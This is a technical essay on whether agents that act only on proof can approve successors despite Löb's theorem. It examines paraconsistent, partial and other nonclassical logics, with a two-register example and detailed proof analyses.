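# Acting only on proof: whether the rule works for agents whose logic is nonclassical and trusts itself

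## The rule of acting only on proof, and why it blocks delegation

Some mathematical models of decision-making describe an agent that performs an action only after proving that the action achieves its goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, used such agents to study self-modification. An agent that can rewrite its own program, or write a new program and delegate work to it, needs a basis for approving the result. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call a design "tiling" if it approves agents much like itself, which approve further agents like themselves, and so on. Because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, an agent built in the most straightforward way cannot approve even an exact copy of itself.

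Proof is an odd standard to hold an agent to, since very little outside mathematics can meet it. Yudkowsky's reason for it, given in the announcement of the paper, is that errors accumulate. If each self-modification carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster through a hundred modifications is about 37%. A proof carries no such risk per step, because everything that follows from true axioms is true. Yudkowsky concedes that the model is very far from how a realistic AI would work, but argues that someone who cannot solve the simple version has little hope with the real one. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) changes the model, treating agents that must prove things as the historical case and working with agents that maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used classical logic, however, and Löb's theorem fails in some other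 logics.

### Proofs, and sentences about proofs

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated so precisely that a machine can check whether someone has applied them correctly. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic, an inconsistent system proves every sentence in its language, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains. The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction.

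Kurt Gödel showed how to express claims about proofs inside arithmetic. He gave every sentence and every proof a code number. We can then calculate whether the number p codes a proof of the sentence with number n, much as we can calculate whether p is divisible by n. So for any sentence φ, there is an arithmetical sentence that holds exactly when some number codes a proof of φ. Logicians write this sentence as □φ and read it as "φ is provable". Here the box always means provable in the agent's own system.

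The claim □φ is that a certain list of sentences, a proof of φ, exists, while φ may be about anything. If the system's axioms are true and its rules are sound, φ is true whenever □φ is. But the system may not be able to prove this about itself. A system is self-trusting if it proves □φ → φ (if φ is provable in this system, then φ) for every sentence φ.

### Two registers

The rule is easiest to understand through a small example. Two registers, memory cells that each hold a number, start at 0. The goal G is that the two numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12. Reaching G scores 20, leaving the registers alone scores 0, and any other setting scores -1000.

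The solution is 2 and 6, in either order. Let b be the action of putting 2 in the left register and 6 in the right. The agent checks that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, which proves b → G, "if b is performed, the goal G is achieved". The proof-based action rule is that the agent may perform an action only after proving such a statement about it. One might want a rule this strict because, with these payoffs, an agent that relied on probabilities would have to be more than 98% sure of a setting before trying it was better than doing nothing.

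Suppose the agent, which we will call the parent, can also build a second agent, the successor, that is quicker at algebra, and leave the registers to it. Both reason in the same formal system and obey the rule. The parent cannot tell beforehand whether the successor will choose 2 and 6 or 6 and 2, and it should not need to, because there would be no point in building a successor if the parent had to work out its every move first.

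The parent ought to be able to approve the successor by the following reasoning, in which b now stands for any action open to the successor:

1. If the successor performs b, it has proved b → G. The parent can see this from the successor's design. In symbols, b → □(b → G).
2. What the successor proves is true. In symbols, □(b → G) → (b → G).
3. So if the successor performs b, then b → G holds; and since b has happened, G comes about.
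4. If the successor does nothing, the registers stay at 0.
5. The successor either does something or does nothing. So building it ends in success or in no change.

The rule strictly demands G, and "success or no change" is weaker than that. The difference is harmless with these payoffs, because the possible results are 20 and 0 and neither is worse than doing nothing. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, keeps the strict rule but adds the assumption that the parent can prove the successor will act in some way. Weaver suggests that this could be trivial where a brute-force method exists and the successor's job is to find a faster one. This applies to the registers, because trying all 81 pairs of numbers from 0 to 8 on paper would find the answer.

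Self-trust enters only at line 2. The successor's system is the parent's system, so a parent that vouches for the successor's proofs is vouching for its own. The remaining lines also rely on logical assumptions. Line 3 gets G from b → G and b, a step called detachment (or modus ponens). It also uses the premise b twice, once to obtain the successor's proof and once to derive G by detachment. Line 5 assumes that the successor either acts or does not. Classical logic allows all of these steps, so the literature on the classical problem can concentrate on line 2.

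### What Löb's theorem forbids

The theorem grew out of the logician Leon Henkin's question of whether a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is itself provable is in fact provable. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that it is. On a referee's suggestion, he also stated the more general result that in a classical system containing basic arithmetic, if □φ → φ is provable, then φ is provable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, the system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only in the trivial case where it already proves φ. The proof depends on a specially constructed self-referential sentence.

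When φ is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, self-trust for φ amounts to the claim that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this claim also proves 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Löb's theorem is more general, since it shows that the system cannot prove self-trust for any sentence it does not already prove.

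The parent can establish line 2 when b is the action of setting the registers to 2 and 6, because it has its own proof that this setting works. But line 2 must hold for *every* action the successor might take. Let c be the action of setting the registers to 1 and 7. Their product is 7, so the parent can prove that c misses the goal. The successor is therefore safe only if it never performs c. It would perform c only if it found a proof of c → G, so the parent has to prove that no such proof exists. But an inconsistent system proves everything, including c → G, so proving that c → G is unprovable would prove the system consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. The rule alone therefore gives the parent no way to rule out a successor that sets the registers to 1 and 7 and loses 1000, even though anyone who accepts the system's consistency can see that this won't happen. (The derivation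 about 1 and 7 has no published source, but it needs only the two theorems.) The parent could trace the successor's whole computation to see where it ends, but it would then be doing the work it meant to delegate.

The same problem arises in simpler tasks than delegation. In one of Weaver's cases, a machine programs an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own system and to report when it has proved a certain sentence. Given the report, the machine can prove that the sentence is provable, but this does not prove the sentence itself, so the machine has to fetch the proof and check it line by line. Weaver gave a spaceship version of this case in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interview, *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014). A builder writes a program to fill in a tedious proof that the ship will not blow up. When the program succeeds, the builder knows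 that a proof of the ship's safety exists but still does not know that the ship is safe.

One repair leaves the logic alone and lets the agent act on either a proof of A or a proof that A is provable. The spaceship can now fly, but the repair doesn't cover every case. Weaver points out that an agent might prove "either A, or A is provable" without proving either half. A proof of either half would permit the action, but a proof of the whole statement does not. A circular standard is meant to cover all such cases by counting an action as acceptable if it reaches the goal *or* if the system proves it acceptable. This is much worse, because it permits every action. Write ψ for "this action is acceptable". Then □ψ → ψ holds by definition, so Löb's theorem makes ψ provable for any action, including setting the registers to 1 and 7.

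Delegation also requires more than these cases do. Weaver points out that the parent must endorse in advance any judgement the successor might make, not just one it has already made. One could forbid the successor to act and use it only to prove theorems, but that would not be delegation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did find constructions within classical logic that let an endless series of agents approve one another, though Weaver notes their "nonstandard flavor".

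The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic, as Ahrenbach (2024) shows for the standard logics of knowledge and belief in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. The usual logic of knowledge adopts self-trust as an axiom: if an agent knows φ, then φ is true. This is fine as long as the language has no self-referential sentences. If they are added, Ahrenbach argues, Löb's reasoning applies to "knows" just as it does to "provable", so the agent knows every sentence. The standard logic of belief fails too, because it includes an axiom that beliefs are consistent. Ahrenbach proposes relaxing the axioms about knowledge and belief. One could also question the classical logic underneath them.

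### Other logics

In classical logic, every sentence is either true or false, and none is both. Some logicians allow *gluts*, which are sentences that are both true and false, or *gaps*, which are sentences that are neither. The best-known candidate for a glut is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) gives the argument that if the sentence is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true.

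Several families of logic offer some hope of proving self-trust without collapse:

- A paraconsistent logic is one in which a contradiction does not entail everything. LP, the Logic of Paradox of the philosopher Graham Priest, is an example; it has the values true, false and both, and one may assert any sentence that is at least true.
- A partial logic allows gaps. The strong Kleene logic K3 is the usual example.
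- A substructural logic drops a general rule about premises. The rule may be contraction, which lets one count a premise used twice as a premise used once, or cut, which chains proofs together (if A yields B and B yields C, then A yields C).
- Weaver's logic of assertibility adds a new notion, that of a sentence's having a perfect rational justification. Its axioms do not let one infer A from "A is assertible", so what the agent gets is a weaker relative of self-trust.

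Löb noticed that the same trick yields a paradox in ordinary language, a short argument that seems to prove any sentence. The argument never uses the word "not", so a logic can tolerate contradictions and still be vulnerable to it.

### Five questions for any such logic

Suppose one of these logics proves □φ → φ for every φ without proving every statement. Line 2 of the parent's reasoning is then valid, but this doesn't show that the parent is safe. A classical system with contradictory axioms also proves self-trust, because it proves everything, and an agent that used it could justify any setting of the registers. The rule was worth having because of several facts about classical proof that nobody had reason to list, and any of them may fail when the logic changes.

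The five questions below are this reference's own attempt at the list and come from no published source. Two of them have forerunners in reader comments on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, under *paraconsistent tiling agents very early draft*, a proposal to give agents of this kind a paraconsistent logic.

1. Does the system prove self-trust? The delegation argument needs it at least for sentences of the form b → G. Some systems prove it in full and some prove only a weaker substitute, in which case one has to see whether the substitute will carry line 2.

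2. Can the agent detach the goal from its proof? The rule has the agent prove b → G and then perform b. Anyone who follows the agent's reasoning expects to conclude G. In some logics that inference is invalid for the most obvious reading of "if", and then the proof that permitted the action does not deliver the goal even by the agent's own lights.

3. Does a proof of success rule out failure? If a consistent classical system proves both b → G and b → ¬G, it also proves that b does not happen. Where there are gluts, both proofs may exist and the agent may still perform b. The payoffs in the register example have no entry for a setting that both reaches the goal and misses it. One commenter on the draft pressed this point, asking what exactly an agent would do that could prove both.

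4. Are there enough proofs for the agent to act at all? An agent that never proves anything obeys the rule perfectly. It also never touches the registers, and earns 0 forever. Most nonclassical logics give up some classical inferences, and the agent might lose the proof about 2 and 6, or the proof that its successor is safe, along with the unwanted ones.

5. Are the proved claims in fact true? Self-trust is itself a theorem of the system, so it cannot be the evidence that the system's theorems are true. That evidence has to come from outside, for instance from a model in which the registers hold ordinary numbers and every theorem about them is correct. Another commenter asked the draft's author for a guarantee of this sort, if only for a limited class of sentences: when the agent has proved that an action leads to the goal, under what conditions is the goal really achieved?

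## Which steps of Löb's proof a different logic can refuse

If a system proves self-trust for every sentence but leaves some sentences unproved, at least one step of Löb's proof must fail in that system. The proof needs only a self-referential sentence, three facts about provability and some rules for "if", and it never uses "not" or "or".

### The proof

For any sentence A, the proof needs a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then A". No finite sentence can contain a full copy of itself, but *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (Dowek, 2023) shows how L can refer to itself through substitution. Each formula with a blank, such as "x is even", has its own code number. Let E be the formula "if the sentence we get by filling the blank in formula number x with x itself is provable, then A", and let e be its code number. L is the sentence we get by filling the blank in E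 with e. L is therefore about the sentence we get by filling the blank in formula number e with e, which is L itself. Using only code numbers and substitution, arithmetic thus proves L ↔ (□L → A), where □L means "L is provable".

The facts about provability are known as the provability conditions:

- *Necessitation*: if the system proves A, it also proves □A. A proof is a finite list, and arithmetic can reproduce the mechanical check that the list is a proof.
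- *Distribution*: □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Put a proof of A → B and a proof of A end to end, add B as a last line, and the result is a proof of B.
- *Introspection*: □A → □□A. This is necessitation again, but proved inside the system. According to the course notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, the derivation in Peano arithmetic takes about a dozen tedious pages.

The proof uses four rules for "if": detachment (from A and A → B, infer B), contraction (from A → (A → B), infer A → B), transitivity (from A → B and B → C, infer A → C), and permutation (from A → (B → C), infer B → (A → C)).

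Now suppose the system proves □A → A. The following version is the one that Graham Priest gives in an essay in Inference (2021).

1. L ↔ (□L → A). Self-referential sentence.
2. L → (□L → A). One half of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → A)). Necessitation.
4. □L → □(□L → A). Distribution and detachment.
5. □L → (□□L → □A). Distribution and transitivity.
6. □□L → (□L → □A). Permutation.
7. □L → (□L → □A). Introspection and transitivity.
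8. □L → □A. Contraction.
9. □L → A. The supposition □A → A, and transitivity.
10. L. The other half of line 1, and detachment.
11. □L. Necessitation.
12. A. Detachment, from lines 9 and 11.

Contraction is easy to miss here. The course notes go from line 5 to line 8 in one step, citing introspection, but deriving □L → □A from □L → (□□L → □A) and □L → □□L uses the premise □L twice.

### Curry's paradox, and a shorter proof

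The logician Haskell Curry published the corresponding paradox about truth in 1942. The course notes illustrate it with Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "If S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that S is true. Then what S states holds, so if S is true, Santa Claus exists. Since we assumed that S is true, Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is exactly what S states. So S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

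The only assumption about truth in Curry's argument is the truth schema, the principle that "A is true" is equivalent to A. Priest describes the standard view as accepting Löb's proof but not Curry's, and so rejecting the truth schema for at least some sentences. He finds this contrast suspicious because the two arguments have the same structure.

They become even more alike if the system has self-trust for every sentence. Löb's theorem assumes self-trust only for A, so its proof must derive □A from □L before it can use that assumption. This is the only step that needs distribution and introspection. Full self-trust also covers L, which makes the step unnecessary.

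| Curry's argument | With full self-trust | What the step uses |
|---|---|---|
| True(S) → (True(S) → A) | □L → (□L → A) | Truth schema for S; or self-trust for L, line 2 and transitivity |
| True(S) → A | □L → A | Contraction |
| True(S) | L, and so □L | Detachment; on the right also necessitation |
| A | A | Detachment |

Hewitt (2009), in *Inconsistency Robustness in Foundations*, gives essentially the argument in the right-hand column and calls it "Löb's Paradox". Whittle (2017), in *Proving Unprovability*, gives a related argument using a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Self-trust and necessitation are enough to produce a contradiction in classical logic there too.

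The conflict is therefore sharper than Löb's theorem by itself suggests. A system proves every sentence whatever if it has all of the following, for one and the same conditional:

- for every A, a sentence L equivalent to □L → A;
- necessitation;
- self-trust;
- detachment, contraction and transitivity.

Distribution and introspection are missing from the list. A logic that gives up either of them, and keeps the rest, still collapses.

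The argument needs neither transitivity, which is on the list, nor permutation, which Priest's own proof uses. This supports his conclusion that there are "only two possible suspects", detachment and contraction. Whittle uses a language in which c names the sentence "c is not provable". If c instead names the sentence "if c is provable, then A", self-trust for that sentence is already □c → (□c → A), so nothing has to be chained together. Contraction gives □c → A, which is the sentence c names, so necessitation gives □c and detachment gives A. (This combination of Whittle's device with Curry's sentence has no published source, but each step is one of the rules above.) The proof uses contraction once and detachment once, so giving up the transitivity of "if" is not enough to block it. A logic without cut escapes only if it also blocks the final detachment between theorems.

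Priest wants an escape because the instances of self-trust are true, and one would expect a good axiom system to capture this. Contraction looks like the more dubious of the two rules, but Priest suspects that arithmetic without it would lose many standard results about numbers. He thinks giving up detachment is more promising, because some inconsistent arithmetics without it prove every arithmetical truth. He also notes that a language may contain several kinds of "if", each with its own Curry paradox, which is why the list above says "one and the same conditional".

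### Two changes that are not enough

Intuitionistic logic, the logic of constructive mathematics, does without the law that every sentence is either true or false. As a way round Löb's theorem it is no use. Dowek's proof of the theorem consists of steps about "if", all of them intuitionistically valid, and none of the twelve lines above needs the missing law. The provability conditions survive too, because they concern the joining and checking of finite lists. The parent may even be worse off than before. Line 5 of its reasoning about the successor was that the successor either does something or does nothing. If the successor has a deadline, this is a finite check and remains intuitionistically provable, but without a deadline the parent would need a separate argument for it. (The logic of Weaver's assertibility system is intuitionistic, but what blocks the paradox there is also the absence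 of a step from "A is assertible" to A.)

The other change concerns truth. A parent might hope to reason that whatever its successor proves is true, and that whatever a true sentence says is the case. For this it would need the word "true" in its language, which can lead to contradiction because of the liar sentence. Saul Kripke showed in 1975 that a language can contain its own truth predicate if the predicate is partial, so that the liar is neither true nor false. Weaver considers adding such a predicate to the agent's system and concludes that it "would not do any better".

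Weaver simply appeals to Löb's theorem, but one can see why it still applies. The gaps in a theory of this sort affect only sentences that contain the word "true", and Löb's proof doesn't contain it. □A is the claim that some number codes a proof of A, which is a claim about numbers even if the proofs themselves use the word "true". If A is "1 × 7 = 12", then L is also a sentence of arithmetic, and every line of the proof stays classical as long as arithmetic does. The parent is therefore in the same position as before with the setting 1 and 7.

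The parent would argue that all the axioms are true and the rules of inference preserve truth, so all the theorems are true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system cannot complete this argument about itself. *A Note on the Unprovability of Consistency in Formal Theories of Truth* distinguishes two ways the argument can fail. Some theories of truth prove that one of their own axioms is false, or that one of their own rules does not preserve truth. Others prove neither but cannot prove that all their axioms are true, which the paper attributes to the fact that no finite list of axioms would yield the same theorems. A parent using the first kind of theory has a proof that something in the system it shares with its successor is wrong, while a parent using the second kind only lacks a reason to trust the successor.

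Whittle proposes treating provability the way Kripke and others have treated truth, by adding a new predicate meant to express "provable in this very theory". The theories he bases on Kripke's work still contain every classical consequence of what they prove. He drops that requirement only in a further approach, based on Haim Gaifman's account of truth, so that the theory can prove more about what it can and cannot prove. Even in that approach, he does not deny that classical logic is correct about derivations.

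This probably would not help the parent, though the following argument is not in Whittle's paper. The parent knows the successor through its design, which arithmetic describes as a program that halts after printing a list that passes a certain check. To derive b → G from this using the new predicate, the parent has to prove that whatever passes the check is provable in the new sense, and that whatever is provable in the new sense holds. If it can prove both for all sentences about the registers, it can also prove that whichever of those sentences pass the check hold, which is the old arithmetical self-trust. Löb's theorem then applies as before, unless arithmetic itself is no longer classical.

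### Changing what counts as a proof

Other approaches also keep the usual rules for "if". Whittle discusses, and rejects, systems with consistency built in. Such a system counts a list of sentences as a proof of A only if it is a proof of A in some ordinary system and that system has no equally short or shorter proof of the negation of A. If the ordinary system is consistent, the modified one has the same theorems. But Peano arithmetic modified in this way proves its own consistency.

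Whittle objects that this trivialises the question. One could modify Gottlob Frege's system, in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction, in the same way, and the result would be consistent but plainly no good. The successor gains a policy of acting on the shorter proof when there are proofs on both sides, but being shorter doesn't make that proof right.

Even if we set this complaint aside, the parent wanted more than consistency. If the system is consistent, necessitation still holds for the modified notion of proof, because the system can check the finitely many shorter lists and confirm that none proves the opposite. So, by the short argument above, the modified system cannot have self-trust for every sentence.

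### Dropping introspection

Ahrenbach's proposal gives up introspection. He works with two operators instead of one, K for "the agent knows that" and B for "the agent believes that", and keeps classical logic. His two logics share these principles:

- distribution, for K and for B;
- truth: Kφ → φ;
- belief consistency: Bφ → ¬B¬φ;
- knowledge entails belief: Kφ → Bφ;
- detachment, and necessitation for K: whatever the logic proves, the agent knows.

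Each logic adds one more axiom that restricts belief. The logic of Reasonable Belief adds Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ, meaning that an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. The logic of Supported Belief adds Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ, meaning that an agent that believes φ does not know that it fails to know φ. The second axiom is weaker. Ahrenbach deliberately leaves out the stronger axiom that an agent believes it knows whatever it believes, partly because that axiom would imply introspection about belief.

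He calls a logic "Löb safe" if every operator either fails one of the conditions of Löb's proof or does not guarantee consistency. His logics are Löb safe. He draws a small model in which an agent believes something without believing that it believes it, and another in which Löb's theorem fails for belief.

But the definition should not depend on whether Löb's theorem can be derived, because the collapse does not need the theorem. K has both truth and necessitation, and with a self-referential sentence those are enough. Schwarz presents this as the formalised Knower paradox in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*. We add to Peano arithmetic a predicate for "I know" and the principle that whatever I know is true. There is a sentence G equivalent to "I do not know G". If I knew G, it would be true, so I would not know it. Hence I do not know G, which is equivalent to G, so we have proved G. It seems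 that anyone who follows the proof comes to know G, yet the proof shows that nobody does. Schwarz points out that the argument does not use the assumption that if I know something, I know that I know it.

Ahrenbach cannot reply that his language has no such sentences, because he insists that it should have them. He argues that people can reason about them, and he criticises the older logics for failing when they are added. His models contain only ordinary sentences, so they don't show whether his own logic would fail too.

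One might try to keep Ahrenbach's account of belief and allow self-reference only in sentences about belief. His example of a reflective sentence is "This agent does not believe this sentence", in symbols φ ↔ ¬Bφ. The following derivation is not in his paper.

1. Kφ → ¬Bφ. By truth, Kφ gives φ, and φ gives ¬Bφ.
2. Kφ → Bφ. Knowledge entails belief.
3. ¬Kφ. From lines 1 and 2.
4. K¬Kφ, and so B¬Kφ. Necessitation, and knowledge entails belief.
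5. ¬Bφ. Believing φ is incompatible with B¬Kφ under Reasonable Belief, and with K¬Kφ under Supported Belief.
6. φ. From line 5 and the self-referential sentence.
7. Kφ. Necessitation. This contradicts line 3.

Both logics are inconsistent with the sentence Ahrenbach uses to explain what a reflective agent is. The axioms he added to keep belief modest let the inconsistency extend from knowledge to belief.

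Some trust can survive if one drops K and keeps B with distribution, necessitation and belief consistency. One model has two possible situations, and in each the agent considers only the other one possible. The registers are the same in both, but φ is true in one and false in the other. Then φ ↔ ¬Bφ holds in both situations, the agent never believes a contradiction, and everything it believes about the registers is true. This last property is line 2 of the parent's reasoning, restricted to sentences that do not mention belief. The model shows only that this one self-referential sentence does no harm, but it suggests that giving up introspection can make a limited kind of trust possible.

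This would have two drawbacks for the parent. First, the parent cannot foresee whether the successor will settle on 2 and 6 or on 6 and 2, so it would like to know that the successor has introspection, meaning that whichever setting the successor believes works, it will also recognise that it believes this. Without introspection, the successor might believe that a setting works and still be unable to establish that the rule permits it to act. Second, the trust does not cover sentences that mention belief, which the successor needs when it considers building a successor of its own.

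Agents that are machines face a further difficulty. Schwarz considers someone whose mathematical beliefs a program could list, and who may have no principle of introspection. If these beliefs are consistent with Peano arithmetic, then "deducible in Peano arithmetic from what I believe" meets all three provability conditions, so Löb's theorem applies to it and again rules out the limited trust in beliefs about the registers. For a mind whose beliefs no program could list, Schwarz shows that awareness of one's own beliefs is enough for the same result. He took this to mean that one cannot consistently believe one's own mathematical beliefs to be consistent. A commenter objected that someone could believe their beliefs are consistent without believing the long arithmetical sentence that encodes this claim, and Schwarz conceded the gap. The gap doesn't help an agent under the proof-based action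 rule, because its only relevant beliefs are the sentences it proves. For such an agent introspection is a theorem of arithmetic, so the designer can't remove it by leaving out an axiom.

### Banning self-reference

The remaining option, which Hewitt takes, is to make L impossible to form. His system, Direct Logic, includes self-trust as a basic rule called Soundness. He uses it to prove in a few lines that mathematics is consistent. If mathematics were inconsistent, it would prove some sentence and its negation. By Soundness, both would then hold, which is a contradiction.

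The proof is worthless as evidence because, as Hewitt himself remarks, its rules would yield the same conclusion "regardless of other axioms". He instead argues for consistency on the grounds that Direct Logic avoids the known paradoxes. It avoids Curry's and Löb's by requiring every expression to have a type. This blocks the usual operator for producing self-referential sentences, because that operator applies a function to itself, and no type fits a function that takes itself as its argument.

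Dowek's construction, however, doesn't apply any function to itself. The function it needs takes the code number of a formula, fills the formula's blank with that number, and returns the code number of the result. Since this function turns numbers into numbers, there is no reason for a typed grammar to exclude it. Hewitt's other defences include that a sentence of Direct Logic may contain any real number as a constant, so there are too many sentences to give each a code number. He also argues that mathematics proves that no program can provably list the theorems of mathematics.

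Neither defence is available to an agent that runs on a computer. Its sentences are finite strings, so they can be numbered, and running its proof search lists its theorems. Hewitt calls a theory "closed" if a program can list its theorems, and his Soundness rule is about mathematics as a whole, which he holds to be open. The parent needs to trust a particular program, which is a closed theory. If the program's theorems include basic arithmetic and trust in its own output, Dowek's construction supplies L, and classical rules for "if" then let the program prove everything.

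One could make the ban effective by removing the code numbers or the arithmetic of substitution, but the parent uses the same tools to describe the successor. Line 1 of its reasoning was b → □(b → G), which means that the successor acts only on a proof. A parent that cannot reason about strings of symbols cannot state this.

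## When "if A then B" and A do not give B

In his Inference essay, Priest would rather give up detachment, the step from "if A then B" and A to B, than contraction. He doesn't have to ban detachment in his own logic, LP, because it already fails there as a result of letting some contradictions be true.

### The Logic of Paradox

We can write LP's values true, both and false as 1, ½ and 0. The value of "not A" is 1 minus the value of A. "A and B" has the lower of the two values and "A or B" the higher. LP reads "if A then B" the way classical mathematics does, as "not A, or B", which gives this table:

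| A → B | B true | B both | B false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true | true | both | false |
| A both | true | both | both |
| A false | true | true | true |

We may assert a sentence if it is only true or both true and false. An inference is valid if it never leads from premises we may assert to a conclusion we may not. If A is both true and false and B is only false, then by the table A → B is also both true and false. We may therefore assert A and A → B but not B, so detachment, the inference from A and A → B to B, is invalid. For example, A could be the liar sentence and B could be 1 × 7 = 12.

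Transitivity fails too. If A is only true, B is both true and false, and C is only false, then A → B and B → C are each both true and false, while A → C is only false. Contraction remains valid because "not A, or not A, or B" always has the same value as "not A, or B".

Thomas (2013) points out in *LP⇒* that every classical tautology is still valid in LP, and that LP loses only inferences. So "if A, and if A then B, then B" is a law of LP. But this law can't replace the rule of detachment, because deriving B from it requires that rule.

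### Merging the large numbers

LP would be no use to the parent if arithmetic didn't work in it. Priest (2006), in *In Contradiction*, describes structures that merge some of the numbers but keep every truth of ordinary arithmetic. With a threshold of 100, for example, 0 to 99 stay as they are, and all the numbers from 100 upward merge into one number that has every property any of them had. Then 150 = 200 is true, because both numerals now name the same number, and also false, because 150 and 200 were different. Paris and Sirokofskich, in *On LP-models of arithmetic*, state that a number differs from itself if and only if at least two of the old numbers were merged into it. Below the threshold, 2 + 6 = 8 is still only true and 1 × 7 = 12 is still only false.

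Priest's Collapsing Lemma shows that merging can give a sentence a second truth value but never removes one. This is because, with "not", "and" and "every", extra values in the parts of a sentence can only add values to the whole. So every truth of ordinary arithmetic is still true, though it may also be false. For instance, it is still true that there is no greatest number, because the merged number is greater than itself.

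The merged arithmetic is the set of sentences that are at least true in this structure. A program can decide whether a sentence belongs to it, because there are only 101 numbers to check, so the set can serve as a list of axioms. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no consistent axiom system can prove all the truths of arithmetic. The merged arithmetic proves them all, and it also proves that 150 ≠ 150. But Tedder (2014) warns in *Axioms for Finite Collapse Models of Arithmetic* that LP is badly suited to ordinary axiomatic reasoning, because almost all the usual inferences with "if" fail.

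Priest proves that such a system has self-trust by showing that □φ → φ is provable for every sentence φ. In LP, □φ → φ means "φ is not provable, or φ". If φ is provable, then so is this disjunction. If φ is not provable, then "φ is not provable" is a truth about numbers and hence a theorem, so the disjunction is again provable.

The self-trust means little, since for an unprovable φ it rests entirely on the theorem ¬□φ. Priest warns that □φ may be a theorem as well. With a threshold of 100, it is a theorem for almost every φ, by an argument that is not in his book. In any usual coding, the codes of sentences are far above 100, so they all merge into one number. Some of those codes belonged to theorems and others did not, so "is provable" is both true and false of the merged number. The merged arithmetic therefore proves both □φ and ¬□φ for every sentence φ whose code is 100 or more. A designer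 could raise the threshold above the codes of the sentences that matter, but a sentence whose only proofs have codes past the threshold would still come out as both provable and not provable.

Some contradictions of this kind are unavoidable in LP, because the Knower paradox still works there with "provable" in place of "known". Let γ be the sentence "γ is not provable". Self-trust for γ is "γ is not provable, or γ". Both halves are the same statement, so γ is a theorem, and by necessitation so is □γ, which contradicts γ. This argument doesn't use detachment, so any LP system with self-trust and necessitation contains a glut about its own proofs. Priest gives the same argument for the ordinary mathematical notion of proof, which he concludes is inconsistent.

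Shapiro (2002), in *Incompleteness and Inconsistency*, thinks this is hard to accept. He built a system called PA*, which combines Peano arithmetic with Priest's semantics and its own truth predicate. PA* proves its own soundness, but anyone who accepts it must also accept that a certain number both is and is not the code of a derivation of γ. We can check a derivation line by line, so it is hard to see what it would mean for it also not to be one. Priest replies that if the code is 37, say, then denying that 37 is the code amounts to saying that 37 ≠ 37, which is true if 37 is one of the merged numbers. He adds that marks of ink need not inherit the contradictions of the abstract proofs they represent. I find the second reply more useful for agents, because the successor's proof is a record in a machine's memory that is either there or not, and the contradiction is in the parent's theory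 of the successor.

### The proposal of 2015

*Paraconsistent Tiling Agents (Very Early Draft)*, posted on 2 April 2015, is the only direct proposal to build self-approving agents on LP. Its system, also called PA*, proves self-trust. A commenter pointed out that one of its results needs self-trust in a general form: for every number x, if φ is provable of x, then φ holds of x. Delegation needs this form too, because the successor's choice isn't fixed in advance.

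Another reader asked which step of Löb's proof fails in PA*. In the comments on the draft, its author guessed that the single sentence "if A, and if A then B, then B" has to fail, or that the self-referential sentence L might not exist. Neither guess is right for LP's own "if". The single sentence is a tautology, and L exists because the equivalence L ↔ (□L → A) is a theorem of arithmetic.

We can find the failing step by checking the twelve lines of the proof in the merged arithmetic, with 1 × 7 = 12 as A. (This check has no published source.) The code of L is above 100, so □L is both true and false. Every line of the form "if □L, then ..." is a theorem because □L is false as well as true. L is itself such a sentence, so it is a theorem, and so is □L. All of the first eleven lines are theorems, but line 12, which is A, is not, so the only step that fails is the last detachment.

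### The parent's argument again

The core of the parent's argument, with its chaining made explicit, is:

1. b → □(b → G). The successor acts only on a proof.
2. □(b → G) → (b → G). Self-trust.
3. b → (b → G). Transitivity, from lines 1 and 2.
4. b → G. Contraction.

In LP the step to line 3 is invalid. Suppose b is true, □(b → G) is both true and false, and G is false. Then lines 1 and 2 are each both true and false, so the parent may assert them, but lines 3 and 4 are false. For example, the parent's premises are compatible with a case in which the successor sets the registers to 1 and 7, the parent's theory contains the claims that the successor had a proof and that it had none, and the goal is missed.

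In LP, A and A → B do not give B, but they do give "B, or A is a glut", as Beall (2013) emphasises in *Free of detachment*. We can apply this wherever the parent needs to detach, and conclude that if the successor performs b, then G comes about, or b is a glut, or □(b → G) is a glut.

A glut in b looks unlikely, because a register either holds a 2 or doesn't. Priest thinks that motion and change involve true contradictions, so he might allow one at the instant the number is written, but the goal concerns the numbers stored afterwards. If we understand an action as a physical event, the step from b and b → G to G seems safe enough.

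Whether □(b → G) can be a glut is a separate question. We know that □γ is one. The draft's author hopes that almost nothing an agent cares about is contradictory, and γ is indeed a peculiar sentence, but b → G is peculiar in much the same way. If the successor performs b as soon as it finds a proof of b → G, then b happens exactly when □(b → G) holds. Replacing b with □(b → G) turns b → G into □(b → G) → G, which is Löb's sentence L with the goal G in place of A.

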